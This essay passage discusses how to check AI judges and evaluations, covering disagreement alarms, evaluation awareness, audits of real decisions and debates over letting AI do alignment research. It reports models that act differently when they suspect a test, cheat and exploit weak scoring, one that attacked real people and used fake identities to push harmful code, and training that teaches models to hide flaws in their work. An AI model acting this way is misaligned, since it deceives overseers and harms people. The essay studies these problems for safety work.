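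A tester can tell that two opposing evaluations of a chess position can't both be right without knowing the position's true value. The tester needs only a rule connecting the answers. The checker that questioned a program about two network diagrams also relied on such rules, and they were strict enough that passing was strong evidence of correctness. Rules about plans are looser. The hospital could check that a verdict stays the same when someone rewords the plan, or that a patient's urgency never falls when the only change is a worse symptom. A contradiction would show that at least one verdict was wrong, but passing would be much weaker evidence of correctness, because a checker that always counts open records would also be consistent.

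Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel's *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) shows how disagreement between judges can reveal that at least one is less accurate than required. Suppose the hospital requires each of two checkers to be right on at least 90 of 100 plans, and they disagree on 30. When two checkers disagree on a yes-or-no question, one is wrong, so together they have made at least 30 errors. If both had met the requirement, they would have made at most 20, so at least one must have failed it.

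This alarm works out which combinations of scores the pattern of verdicts allows, and goes off only if none of them meets the requirement. It therefore never gives a false alarm, and unlike the three-judge formula, it doesn't assume that errors are independent. However, it doesn't show which checker is at fault, and it stays silent when checkers make the same mistakes, so the two copies would never set it off. If the alarm is silent, the checkers' accuracy could still be anything, including zero.

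Together, these methods are better at showing that some judge is unreliable than at showing that one is reliable. To establish reliability, the hospital needs information from outside the group of judges. The usual way to get it is to test a checker on cases whose answers people already know.

### When a model suspects a test

The result of a known-answer test applies to real work only if the checker behaves the same way in both, and a model that recognises tests might not. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's account of work by the UK's AI Security Institute. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor was watching.

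Suppose a checker misses 2% of bad plans when it suspects a test and 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, its measured miss rate will be about 2.7%. If it suspects a test for only 5% of real plans, its miss rate in real use will be about 19%. These miss rates are invented, and the 96% alone doesn't show that suspicion changes the miss rate, because a model can consider whether it is in a test and then behave as usual.

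Evidence about behaviour is thinner. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative and chose the line that seemed most likely to have an effect, so the result may overstate how much ordinary hints matter.

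Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's wider set of tempting tasks, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But it still exploited a flaw in a public programming test, and peralice thought that elsewhere it lied and exploited weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5. If that is right, the gap partly reflects Fable's ability to recognise a trap.

Anthropic's audit looked inside the model for signs that awareness of being tested affected what it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. Developers need "evaluation invariance", meaning that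 the model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) mentions that in July 2026, during the institute's own testing, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used false identities to press a real developer into approving harmful code.

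Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says the setting is simulated. This is sensible, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a test can do real damage.

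When models can tell they are being tested, developers also can't be sure whether they have fixed a problem. According to XenoSpectrum, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in such tests, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. Both explanations fit the test results, but they predict different behaviour in use.

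The hospital can avoid part of the problem by auditing real decisions. Each month, staff could phone 300 randomly chosen patients whose removal from the list the checker had approved. If none of them still needed treatment, the share of wrongful removals among all those approved would probably be below 1%. The audit wouldn't have to be secret, because a checker that couldn't tell which decisions staff would examine would risk being caught whenever it behaved differently. The agent and the checker must have no say in choosing the patients. Staff must also keep trying those who don't answer, because the patients who are hardest to reach may be the ones who were wrongly removed.

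Such an audit finds harm only after it has happened, and only if somebody can observe it. It suits removals from a list, which staff can reverse, but wouldn't suit a decision where the first failure is a catastrophe.

### Letting AI check research on AI safety

Some researchers want AI systems to do much of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and to judge whether that research is sound. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes the dispute over this idea. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, accepts that nobody is ready to align systems more intelligent than people. He thinks an easier goal would be enough: a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. That model could then work on aligning the more intelligent systems.

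Joe Carlsmith, who also works at Anthropic and supports automating this research, has pointed out that a system capable enough to help substantially would also be in a position to take power from people. Developers would therefore need to solve a good part of the alignment problem before they could safely use the system to work on it. Seth Herd of the Astera Institute, a research organisation, adds that good behaviour in today's limited roles is very little evidence of how more independent and capable systems would behave.

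Herd also worries about honest mistakes, because he finds models "better at saying things that sound right than things that are right". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks training contributes to this by penalising models that point out problems in their own work. An AI that does research and has learned not to point out such problems could pass this habit on to the models it helps to train. If each generation had a 95% chance of preserving honest checking in the next, and nothing repaired failures, honest checking would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations.

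The alignment researchers Transformer asked knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is ready to do safety research independently, and no agreement on what would be good enough. Developers could build part of such a benchmark by planting errors in research papers and counting how many an AI reviewer finds. But a model may recognise this kind of known-answer test, and the planted errors would be ones that people already understand. Three AI reviewers from different companies could check each other, although their agreement would mean less if the most capable models make similar mistakes.

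Leike's plan looks most promising for research whose results people can test. If an AI proposes a new lie detector, researchers can try it on models they have trained to lie. They can't yet try it on a model far more capable than any that exists, and they have no trusted judge for an AI's argument that the detector will still work there. Success on testable work is some evidence that the AI's judgement is good in general, but only if the AI uses the same habits of reasoning on questions that people can't test.

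Greenblatt argues for using AI researchers anyway, on the grounds that people won't have better options if progress speeds up. This could justify relying on a reviewer whose miss rate nobody knows, but it doesn't lower the miss rate. Transformer's article argues that regulation could give researchers more time, but expresses doubt that governments will find the political will. More time would help most if researchers used it to collect cases with known outcomes, because the comparisons between judges can't supply them.
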